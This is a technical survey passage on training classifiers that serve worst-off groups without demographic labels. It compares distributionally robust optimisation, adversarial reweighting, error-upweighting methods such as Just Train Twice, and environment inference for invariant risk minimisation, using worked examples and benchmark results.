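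A group whose share π is below α gets no useful guarantee, because its mean loss can be as high as α/π times CVaR_α. Lowering α extends the guarantee to smaller groups but weakens it. At α = 0.12, the lender can guarantee only that each group's error rate is at most 100%, which is true of any model.

### Chi-squared DRO and the users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues use a related method, chi-squared DRO. Both it and CVaR give each example a weight w, with the weights averaging 1, and take the highest weighted loss that their limits on the weights allow. CVaR allows no weight above 1/α, while chi-squared DRO limits how far the weights spread by requiring E[(w − 1)²] ≤ r.

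Picking out a group with share α means giving its members a weight of 1/α and everyone else zero. The average squared deviation is then 1/α − 1, or 4 for a group of 20%. Hashimoto and colleagues set r to (1/α − 1)², which is 16 in this case and so more than large enough. The highest weighted loss is again an upper bound on the mean loss of every group with a share of at least α. Its dual form, with the constant that Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give for this choice of r, is

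the minimum over η of { η + C √E[(ℓ − η)₊²] }, with C = √(1 + (1/α − 1)²).

The formula makes training simple. For a fixed η, the algorithm ignores every example with a loss below η and minimises the average squared amount by which the other losses exceed η. It then repeats this for other values of η. Squaring gives the largest losses the most weight. The bound is looser than CVaR's. For the model with 12% errors and α = 0.2, chi-squared DRO cannot rule out any error rate up to 100% for the worst-off group. With r = 4, it would rule out error rates above 77%.

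Hashimoto and colleagues had another reason to protect the worst-off group: unfairness can grow when a company retrains its model on the users who remain. Suppose a system must guess one number for everybody. Half its users want −1, half want 1, and the loss is the squared distance. The guess with the lowest average loss is 0, which serves both halves equally. If chance leaves slightly more users in the first half, that guess moves towards −1, the second half's loss rises, and more of its members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that any small imbalance of this kind grows when the share of users who stay falls exponentially with their loss. ERM can therefore turn a fair model into an unfair one even if the users' preferences don't change.

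DRO can interrupt this process. If the worst group's loss stays low enough in each round, enough of its members stay to keep its share above α, and the bound still covers the group in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that a company could hardly verify the exact condition. They ran a simulation with two groups that started at equal size. Under ERM, accuracy for whichever group became the minority usually collapsed after about 300 rounds of retraining, while DRO kept it near 80%.

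They also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American and Standard-American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets using one of the systems, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate users joining and leaving. DRO raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the other tweets. Because the workers were copying assigned tweets, the experiment measured how well each system suited a dialect.

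Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the "minority" that DRO protects may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Why DRO can choose the same classifier as ERM

A deeper problem is that DRO can choose the model that is worse for the worst-off group. Suppose the lender in the example with 12% errors is choosing between two models. Model 1 is wrong about 40% of people in a group of 200 and 5% of the other 800, which makes 120 errors. Model 2 is wrong about 14% of each group, which makes 140. Model 2 is better for the worst-off group, but at α = 0.2, CVaR is 60% for Model 1 and 70% for Model 2, so DRO chooses Model 1, as does ERM.

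When every loss is 0 or 1, CVaR is the overall error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, so it doesn't depend on where the errors fall. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves the same for a broad family of DRO methods that includes the chi-squared version. As long as worst-case error is below 100%, it ranks models in the same order as ordinary error. Models whose worst-case error is 100% are all tied. With α = 0.2 and the radius that Hashimoto and colleagues use, worst-case error under chi-squared DRO reaches 100% at an overall error rate of only 5.9%.

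Because DRO can reweight individuals freely, the worst "group" it can construct consists of the cases the model gets wrong, plus enough others to reach the required size. Wang and colleagues object in their survey that focusing on misclassified cases may do little for communities that are actually disadvantaged.

Zero–one loss is hard to optimise, so actual training uses smoother losses, which are larger for confident mistakes than for narrow ones. Two models with equally many errors can therefore have different CVaR. This allows DRO to differ from ERM, but Hu and colleagues show that the difference is limited. If the model can represent any rule, DRO with the usual classification losses has a solution that makes the same decisions as the most accurate classifier for the training data. For a restricted model with a single numerical output, such as a linear score, ERM could also reach any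 solution that DRO training reaches by using a steeper loss, which grows faster as errors get larger. DRO may therefore still help when a model is too simple to serve everybody well, but it does so by giving more weight to extreme cases.

### Outliers and wrong labels

The cases with the highest losses may be members of a neglected group, or they may be mistakes in the data. Suppose the lender has recorded the wrong outcome for 50 of its 1,000 applicants, and its model confidently predicts the true outcome for everyone. Those 50 applicants then have the highest losses. At α = 0.2 they make up a quarter of the 200 cases that CVaR counts, and training pushes the model to reproduce the recording errors.

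Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. Both CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, on average and in the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training records in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 on which an ERM model had the highest loss. On the remaining data, DRO became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set, DRO deteriorated badly again, while ERM hardly changed. The label flipping is stronger evidence than the removal because the researchers knew which labels were wrong, whereas the removal may have discarded people whom the model served badly along with genuine errors.

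Their remedy, DORO, drops the highest ε share of losses in each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The groups overlap, and CelebA and CivilComments have 16 each. The task in CivilComments, the benchmark version of the Civil Comments collection, is to recognise toxic comments.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
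|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO improved on plain DRO every time, though on COMPAS it beat ERM by less than half a point. On CelebA, even plain CVaR did much better than ERM in the worst group, although average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%. The equivalence that Hu and colleagues describe therefore does not always hold in practice.

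The formal bound accounts for little of these gains. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, but DORO worked best with α = 0.25. At that setting, the bound for a group that small is about 31 times CVaR. Zhai and colleagues also prove a bound for DORO under mild conditions, but it is at least three times the trimmed CVaR. For the lender with 12% errors, trimming 1% of the data leaves a CVaR of 56%, so the bound is at least 168%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

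Trimming can also hurt the people DRO is supposed to protect, because an algorithm that uses only losses can't distinguish a rare kind of person from an error in the data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO dropped 0.5% of examples. That is more than half the size of the smallest group, so the filter could in principle discard most of that group.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, separately object that nobody has proved that DORO's algorithm comes close to the best model by its own standard. They give such a proof for their own method, whose error is at most of order √ε even if an adversary corrupts a share ε of the training data. But the method guards against a different kind of change, in which everyone's features shift by a small distance on average, and it works for linear models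 with convex losses. In that setting, DRO amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. It does not single out people with high losses, so it offers a hidden minority no special protection.

### An adversary that must recognise the group

Another reply to both objections is to restrict which people the algorithm may upweight together. In adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), which Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, introduced, a second model called the adversary sets the weights. It sees each person's features and outcome but not the loss on that person, and gives each of the n training examples a score f between 0 and 1. The weight is

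λᵢ = 1 + n f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ).

Training alternates between the two models. The adversary changes f to raise the weighted loss, and the main model changes its predictions to lower it. The added 1 keeps every example in training.

Suppose the adversary can distinguish only five areas of 200 applicants each, and the lender's 120 errors are split 60, 15, 15, 15 and 15 among them. To upweight the 60 errors in the first area, the adversary must also upweight the 140 correct decisions there. The worst error rate it can find is therefore 30%, compared with 60% for CVaR, which can gather all 120 errors into one group. Spreading the errors more evenly over the areas would lower the 30% figure even if the total stayed the same, so ARL can select a model that ERM would not. The adversary cannot single out clerical errors scattered at random, because they follow no pattern it could learn.

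ARL can protect only groups whose membership correlates with the features and outcomes. If B's members live in all five areas in equal numbers, the adversary cannot single them out, and they could suffer most of the errors in every area. A more flexible adversary can find smaller groups, but one that is too flexible can pick out individual mistakes, and ARL then has the same faults as DRO. Lahoti and colleagues found that a simple linear adversary worked best on their small datasets.

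The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table gives the lowest AUC among the groups, as a percentage. Adult is the census income data, and LSAC covers law school admissions.

| Dataset | ERM | Chi-squared DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.7 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| LSAC | 79.0 | 68.3 | 79.8 |
| COMPAS | 67.4 | 61.6 | 65.8 |

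The gains are small, but Lahoti and colleagues obtained them without using group labels to tune the models, which is rare in this literature. The failure on COMPAS fits their explanation, since a linear model could infer race from the other data with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. Where most people belong to one race, these accuracies overstate how well the model infers race, because always guessing the majority would also score well. COMPAS outcomes are also known to be noisy, and ARL's performance fell when the researchers flipped labels at random on Adult. DRO's fell much further once the share of wrong labels exceeded the α of 0.2 they had chosen.

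### Lower worst-group loss is not parity

None of these methods aims to make groups equal, and reducing errors can widen the gap between groups' approval rates. A perfect predictor would cut the first lender's error rate from 20% to zero in both groups, but the approval gap would grow from 12 points to 20, the difference between the groups' repayment rates.

Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with a method that uses race and sex labels to narrow differences in false-positive rates. That method narrowed them, but on Adult the AUC of its worst-off group was 83.5, lower than ERM's 86.7. On LSAC it was 80.5, slightly better than ARL's. Narrowing a gap can help or harm the worst-off group, depending on whether the method improves predictions for one group or worsens them for the other.

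The worst group's error rate is usually the better target for medical scans, because no patient benefits when others get a worse diagnosis. But a low error rate for that group is not evidence that a lender has met a legal duty to equalise approval rates.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

A third family of methods starts from a theory of why models fail. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed that a network relies on a spurious feature when that feature is easier to learn than the real one, and that it learns the easier feature first. In a version of Colored MNIST where each digit usually has its own colour, a network trained to name the digit relies on colour, but one trained to name the colour isn't misled by the digit. The examples a network gets wrong early in training should therefore be the ones for which the spurious feature gives the wrong answer.

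Their method trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that favours examples it already finds easy, which makes it rely on the shortcut even more. The second gives each example the weight

W = loss of the first network / (loss of the first + loss of the second).

If the first network gives the right answer for a digit in an unusual colour a probability of 10% and the second gives it 50%, their losses are 2.30 and 0.69 and the digit's weight is 0.77. For a digit in its usual colour, with probabilities of 99% and 80%, the weight is 0.04. When 99.5% of the training digits had their usual colour, ordinary training classified about 35.3% of test digits with balanced colours correctly, and Learning from Failure about 63.4%. Group DRO, which used colour labels, reached 59.7%.

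Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, simplified the idea:

1. Train an ordinary model, but stop it early so that it cannot memorise the data.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Repeat those examples many times in the training data and train a new model from scratch.

They compared worst-group accuracy on the same benchmarks. For CivilComments, they defined the groups by pairing each of eight identities that a comment might mention, such as Muslim or female, with each label, toxic or non-toxic.

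| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO across these datasets and a fourth, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence contradicts another. Average accuracy fell, for example from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with group labels, and the gains vanished when they tuned for average accuracy instead.

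Just Train Twice and CVaR both upweight high-loss examples but get different results, possibly because CVaR chooses its examples afresh at every step. On Waterbirds, water birds on land were about 1% of the training data. Their share of the examples CVaR upweighted varied between 1% and 10%, compared with a steady 19% for Just Train Twice. When the researchers updated the list of mistakes every 10 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 passes. Frequent updates seem to shift training away from the neglected group.

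Part of the benefit comes from correcting an imbalance between outcomes rather than from finding hidden groups, and this correction requires no group labels or second model. The list of mistakes on Waterbirds also contained many water birds on water, for which the shortcut works, because water birds of any kind are rare in the training data. Removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. ARL also partly corrected an imbalance between outcomes. Lahoti and colleagues noticed that its adversary gave high weights to everyone with a high income on Adult, including people whom the model classified correctly. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels matched group DRO on CivilComments. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work in which ERM on class-balanced data also improved results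 for the worst group.

Other later work questioned reweighting itself. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, found that group DRO can overfit small groups. He trained a network's features on one part of the data and its final classification layer on another, and this consistently compared well with both group DRO and Just Train Twice. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) rejects reweighting more broadly. Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues show one way reweighting can fail. Once a network fits every training example, all the losses are near zero, so weighting them differently changes little.

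Error-based methods also help only when a better model could avoid the mistakes. A water bird on land still looks like a water bird, so a network that sees enough of them can learn to ignore the background. But if members of group B have short credit histories, a lender's data may not distinguish those who will repay from those who won't. Repeating B's misclassified applicants twenty times in the training data would not add the missing information.

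## How do methods infer domains from unlabelled data?

Just Train Twice splits the training data into examples that a first model gets right and examples it gets wrong, then repeats the wrong ones. Environment inference also uses an algorithm to split the data, but it treats the resulting sets as domains and passes them to a method that normally needs domain labels. That method is usually invariant risk minimisation (IRM), and which domains are useful depends on how IRM uses them.

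### Invariant risk minimisation with known domains

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the problem with an outcome Y, a cause X₁ and an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²; Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²; X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

Suppose σ² is 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second. The best linear prediction of Y from both features gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Predicting from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both domains. That prediction is less accurate on the training data, but it keeps working in a new domain where X₂ no longer follows Y.

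IRM searches for features Φ on which a single classifier w is the best choice in every domain:

minimise over Φ and w the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over domains e, subject to w minimising R_e(·∘Φ) in every e,

where R_e is the average loss in domain e. Solving this directly is slow, because every change to the features changes the best classifier in each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself, and solves

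minimise over Φ the sum over e of { R_e(Φ) + λ [dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]² }.

The squared term is the gradient penalty introduced earlier. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and each domain's best classifier, fails close to the right answer. As the features rely less on X₂, the best classifiers compensate with ever larger coefficients, so the distance grows, and it drops to zero only when the features don't use X₂ at all.

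In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other. Suppose a model uses only colour and gives the label suggested by the colour a probability of 85%. With log loss, each image contributes (p − y)f to the derivative, where p is the predicted probability of label 1 and f = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is −0.26 if colour and label agree and +1.47 if they don't. The average is −0.087 in the 90% domain, where the model should be more confident, and +0.087 in the 80% domain, where it should be less confident. A model that uses only shape and gives the label suggested by the shape a probability of 75% has a derivative of zero in both domains. However, its loss summed over the domains is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour model, so its IRMv1 objective is lower only if λ is above about 19.

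In the original experiment, IRM correctly classified 66.9% of test images and ERM 17.1%. A model trained on grey images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.0%.

IRM also needs suitable domains. Two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so the penalty has no differences to detect. Splitting on an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also destroy the stable relation IRM is meant to find. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues covers linear models and requires more domains as the number of features grows, although two were enough for the digits. Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, add that IRM needs data from all domains at once, which is difficult when hospitals supply their records one after another.

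### Choosing domains that break a first model

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, creates two domains from pooled data:

1. Train a reference model Φ̃, normally by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each example i a probability qᵢ(1) of belonging to domain 1 and qᵢ(2) = 1 − qᵢ(1) of belonging to domain 2. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model violate invariance as strongly as possible:

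   maximise over q the sum over e of | d/dw (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ(w·Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ) | at w = 1.

3. Draw a domain for each example from its probabilities, and train a new model from scratch on the two domains, using IRM or another method such as group DRO.

IRM changes the model to reduce its penalty on fixed domains. EIIL's second step instead holds the model fixed and changes the domains to increase that penalty. In his thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) describes this as making use of ERM's tendency to learn spurious features.

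For the colour model above, the objective is largest when every image that contributes −0.26 is in one domain and every image that contributes +1.47 is in the other. This raises it to 0.44, from 0.087 for the domains supplied with the dataset. Colour now agrees with the label in every image of one domain and in no image of the other, so the sufficiency gap rises from 0.1 to 1, its maximum. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, because the dataset's designers flipped labels and colours independently. Shape is therefore still invariant, and it is clearer than with the original domains that colour is not.

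With log loss and a single output, (p − y)f is negative whenever the reference model is right and positive whenever it is wrong, so the best split under this objective always separates the examples the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

Creager and colleagues reach the same split through a simpler, binned version of EIIL. It groups examples with similar reference scores into bins. Within each bin, it puts the examples labelled 1 in one domain and those labelled 0 in the other, so the same score goes with opposite labels in the two domains. In a bin with scores near 0.9, the examples labelled 1 are the reference model's right answers and those labelled 0 are its mistakes. A very confident model's scores fall into only two bins, one near 0 and one near 1. If the right answers from both bins go into the same domain, this method splits the examples by error.

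The bins also allow a split that puts all the 1s in one domain and all the 0s in the other. This split violates invariance just as strongly, but the domain then reveals the outcome, so no feature can be invariant. Splitting directly by error avoids this problem, provided the reference model makes both kinds of mistake.

Splitting by error also changes how much each image counts. IRM adds up the average losses of the domains, so a small domain counts as much as a large one. The images that the colour model gets wrong make up 15% of the data but get half the weight. Colour then agrees with the label in exactly half of the weighted data, so it is useless for predicting the label even if λ is zero. In this respect, EIIL does the same as Just Train Twice.

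### What EIIL achieved

On Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues discarded the domain labels and kept IRM's published settings.

| Method | Domain labels used | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| EIIL | No | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| EIIL, binned | No | 73.9% | 69.0% |
| Adversarial reweighting (ARL) | No | 88.9% | 20.7% |
| Learning from Failure, default setting | No | 15.0% | 90.0% |
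| ERM on grey images | No | 75.3% | 72.6% |

EIIL did slightly better than IRM with the original domains, as the larger sufficiency gap would suggest, though results varied by more than 2 points from run to run. Learning from Failure has the highest test score, but only because it learned the reverse of the training set's link between colour and label, which happens to suit the test set. It classified just 15% of the training images correctly.

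On Waterbirds, group DRO with EIIL's inferred domains reached 78.7% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO with the true labels. Its average accuracy was 0.4 points lower than ERM's. One inferred domain contained most of the water birds on land and land birds on water. The reference model had seen the training data only once, and training it for longer made EIIL perform worse. Creager and colleagues suspect that the network learns to use the background early, so its early mistakes are the most informative.

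The result on CivilComments looks similar, but the gain came from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments rather than from discovering hidden groups. Worst-group accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 61.6% for ERM and 69.8% for group DRO with identity labels. Creager and colleagues split the comments by error and chose the reference model by its effect on worst-group accuracy in labelled validation data. The selected model gave every comment the same answer, so it was right about one class and wrong about the other, and the inferred domains were the two classes themselves.

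The last dataset, Adult-Confounded, is an altered version of the American census data. In the original training data, 31% of non-Black men, 11% of non-Black women, 19% of Black men and 6% of Black women have high incomes. Creager and colleagues resampled the data so that 94% of men and 6% of women in both racial groups have high incomes in the training data, and reversed these figures in the test data. A model that predicts income from sex alone is therefore right 94% of the time in training and 6% of the time in testing. EIIL with IRM reached 78.8% accuracy on the test data, adversarial reweighting 61.3% and ERM 31.1%. These results are optimistic because Creager and colleagues used the test data to choose the best of 20 settings for each method.

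A further experiment on these data separated the effect of the new weights from that of the penalty. IRM with randomly assigned domains scored 17.6%. Using the inferred domains without the penalty gave 69.2%, and adding the penalty raised this to 79.8%. Most of the improvement over ERM therefore came from giving the mistakes more weight.

Because IRM's constraint matches sufficiency, Creager and colleagues also compared scores with actual outcomes in each of the four groups. On the training data, the same score corresponded to more similar outcomes across groups under EIIL than under adversarial reweighting. Differences remained, so EIIL did not fully satisfy the fairness constraint.

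### When the reference model has learned the right feature

Everything so far depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. Across the two training domains combined, colour predicts the label 85% of the time, so ERM relies on it in the standard version. When only 5% of labels are flipped, shape predicts the label 95% of the time, and ERM relies on shape instead.

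EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% of labels were flipped. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a rule based only on colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the reference model caused the failure.

The method fails when the two features in the earlier calculation are swapped. Suppose the reference model uses only shape and 5% of labels are flipped. The model is then wrong only on the images with flipped labels, so shape agrees with the label in every image of one inferred domain and in none of the other. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of images in both domains. By IRM's criterion, colour is therefore invariant and shape is spurious. A model that follows this criterion relies on colour and is right on about 10% of test images.

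A simulated regression problem gave the same result. When the ERM reference model relied on the effect of the outcome, EIIL estimated the weight on the cause with a squared error of 0.15, compared with 0.67 for IRM with the true domains. The advantage disappeared when Creager and colleagues built reference models that relied more on the cause. A user with only pooled data cannot tell which case applies, so using EIIL means assuming that ERM has relied on the wrong variable.

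### Clustering into hidden subclasses

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, which infers domains from a model's features instead of its mistakes. It addresses cases where one recorded class contains several kinds of example, such as collapsed lungs with and without chest drains. GEORGE trains an ERM model, takes the features from the layer before the output, and compresses them to a few dimensions. It then clusters each class separately, choosing the number of clusters automatically, and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups.

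Sohoni and colleagues' method makes two main assumptions. Each hidden subclass must belong to a single class, so a lender's subclasses would combine group and outcome, such as women who repay. Subclasses must also occupy different regions of the feature space, and the theoretical guarantee requires each to follow its own Gaussian distribution there. Sohoni and colleagues have a good argument for expecting some separation between subclasses of the same class when the model is more accurate on one than the other. If the two had the same distribution of features, the model would make the same predictions for both and be equally accurate on them.

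Subclasses don't always differ enough in a model's features for clustering to isolate them. On Waterbirds, 5% of the water birds were on land. GEORGE found a cluster that contained 91% of these, but they made up only 19% of the cluster. Group DRO on such clusters still raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA, it raised accuracy for blond men from 40.3% to 53.7%, far below the 89.3% that group DRO reached with true labels. Replacing the ERM features with those of a network pretrained on a much larger image collection raised accuracy for blond men to 87.3%. But this made results worse on the other datasets, and GEORGE did not choose between the feature sets automatically.

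GEORGE's clusters can also help an auditor. The ERM model averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds but only 76.8% in the worst cluster, which reveals much of the drop to its true worst-group accuracy of 63.3%. On skin-lesion images, the clusters separated benign lesions photographed with a coloured patch from those without one. They often also isolated a harder set, in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy. Retraining on the clusters brought almost no improvement there. Unlike most work on worst-group accuracy, these experiments used no group labels for tuning.

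On Colored MNIST, GEORGE scored 12.8%, slightly below ERM. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because GEORGE assumes that all members of a domain share a class. The domains that expose colour as a spurious feature contain both classes, and because a quarter of the labels are flipped, many images also look like members of the other class.

### Sorting by the relation between features and outcome

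Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) alternates between finding domains and finding invariant features, so it does not rely on one fixed reference model. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, repeat three steps:

1. Fit several prediction models to the data and assign each example, with some probability, to the model that predicts its outcome best. In the first round, the models use all the features.
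2. Treat the clusters as domains and select the features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them.
3. Return to step 1 using only the remaining features, whose relation to the outcome seems to change.

Leaving out the stable features makes the clusters easier to distinguish, which in turn helps to identify more unstable features.

Liu, Hu and colleagues use photographs of cats and dogs to show why inferred domains can be better than recorded ones. Suppose that in each of two recorded domains, 90% of the pictures taken in water show cats, but the photographer Irma took 90% of the cat pictures in one domain and 10% in the other. Comparing the domains shows that the photographer's signature is unreliable, but the background looks invariant. If each domain mixes two sources, one with cats in water and the other with cats on grass, separating the sources shows that the background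 is unreliable too.

HRM assumes that some features have the same relation to the outcome in every domain and contain all the systematic information about it, while the other features' relation to the outcome varies freely. The proof that a suitable split exists also assumes that the pooled data include every domain that will matter later. HRM selects columns of a table, so each column must be either stable or unstable.

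Their simulations meet these assumptions. In one, 95% of the training data came from a domain where a spurious feature rose with the outcome, and 5% from a domain where it fell as the outcome rose. The table gives prediction errors over ten test domains.

| Method | Domain labels used | Average error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| EIIL | No | 0.507 | 0.613 |
| HRM, one round | No | 0.488 | 0.577 |
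| HRM | No | 0.449 | 0.465 |
| IRM | Yes | 0.456 | 0.472 |

EIIL did no better than ERM here and much worse in a second simulation, where the spurious features were effects of the outcome. In the most distant test domain, EIIL's error was 1.88, compared with 0.69 for ERM and 0.32 for HRM, although its training error was the lowest. A right-or-wrong split would produce this pattern if the reference model relied mainly on the stable features. The comparison may not be exact, because Liu, Hu and colleagues' formula for EIIL optimises the model and the domains against each other, whereas Creager and colleagues freeze the reference model first. On three real datasets, about car insurance, incomes and house prices, HRM did best in 16 of 18 test domains.

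Selecting columns doesn't work for images, where every pixel depends on both the object and its background. A follow-up paper, *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), therefore applies the same idea to features derived from a neural network. After each round, the method subtracts the direction that the invariant model uses and clusters what remains. This avoids a problem the paper identifies with clustering on an invariant model's own features, where domains become harder to tell apart as training removes domain-specific information.

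### Newer ways to construct domains

*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) studies the problem in medical data pooled from different scanners and imaging types, where the source of each image is not recorded. It aims for a model that works on new scanners and imaging types without domain labels in training or in use. Other recent work has changed the definition of a domain or how an algorithm chooses one.

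*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns trajectories, which are records of how a system changes over time, to domains. It fits the assignment and the model together to minimise prediction error, even when the number of domains is unknown. This is closer to HRM's clustering than to EIIL, which searches for the assignment on which a fixed model fails most clearly.

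Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, create domains by altering the data, for example by rotating images or changing how strongly colour goes with the label. Their method, UAED, learns a probability distribution Π over such transformations while it trains the model:

minimise over the model and Π { average loss under Π + η × invariance penalty + β × KL(Π‖Π₀) },

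where KL(Π‖Π₀) measures how far Π has moved from a starting distribution Π₀. The last term matters because UAED minimises the penalty over the domains as well as the model. Without it, Π could shrink to a single transformation, and the variance of the loss across domains, one of the penalties on offer, would then be zero for any model. The penalty can also be that of IRM, and there is a version for group DRO. Matymov and colleagues found that the adaptive versions improved worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks.

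They also prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, moving to another mixture of the same transformations within KL distance ρ of Π raises the expected loss by at most √(ρ/2). That is 0.1 for ρ = 0.02 and 0.5 for ρ = 0.5. The bound does not cover changes that the transformations cannot produce. UAED therefore replaces domain labels with knowledge of what might vary. This knowledge is easy to supply for the colour of a digit, but a lender would need a way to alter everything in an application that reflects ethnicity.

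*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a check to run before training on constructed domains. The check measures how much information the features carry about the assigned domain and requires at least 0.05 nats (a unit of information) from the best single feature. The paper argues that if the features cannot predict the domain, the invariance penalty has nothing to act on.

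That reasoning does not hold for domains that also depend on the outcome. In EIIL's split of Colored MNIST, 85% of red images and 85% of green images fall in the same domain, so colour carries no information about the domain. Shape alone carries none either. If colour and shape were two columns in a table, the check would reject the split that exposes colour most clearly.

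## What can invariance methods still estimate without domain labels?

EIIL works only if its reference model relies on the spurious feature, and a better algorithm would still need some assumption of this kind. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and outcomes alone do not determine which features are invariant, no matter how many examples there are.

With domain labels, an analyst can estimate how each feature relates to the outcome in every domain and see where the relation changes. Without them, the data determine only one pooled distribution,

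P(X, Y) = Σ_d α_d P(X, Y | D = d),

where α_d is the share of examples from domain d. The analyst can still estimate anything that depends only on the left-hand side, such as a model's overall accuracy or how well each feature predicts the outcome on average. Whether a feature is invariant depends on the separate terms on the right, and different terms can have the same sum.

### Two worlds with the same data

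The counterexample of Lin and colleagues has two binary features and an outcome that is 1 half the time. It matches Colored MNIST, so we can call the features shape and colour. In the pooled data, shape agrees with the outcome 75% of the time and colour 85%. The data come equally from two domains.

In the stable-shape world, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. In the stable-colour world, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both domains, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one domain and 70% in the other. Within each domain, shape's agreement with the label is independent of colour's, so multiplying the rates gives the share of each combination.

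| Features that agree with the label | Stable shape, domain 1 | Stable shape, domain 2 | Stable colour, domain 1 | Stable colour, domain 2 | Pooled, either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 67.5% | 68% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 15% | 7.5% | 12% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20% | 22.5% | 17% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5% | 2.5% | 3% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

Averaging the two domains of either world gives the last column. A single domain with constant rates of 75% and 85% would give the same column, so the pooled data do not even show that there are two domains.

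The choice matters when the model is used in a new domain. Suppose the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time there. If shape is the stable feature, a model that follows shape is right 75% of the time and a model that follows colour is right 10% of the time. If colour is stable, the shape model is right 10% of the time and the colour model 85%.

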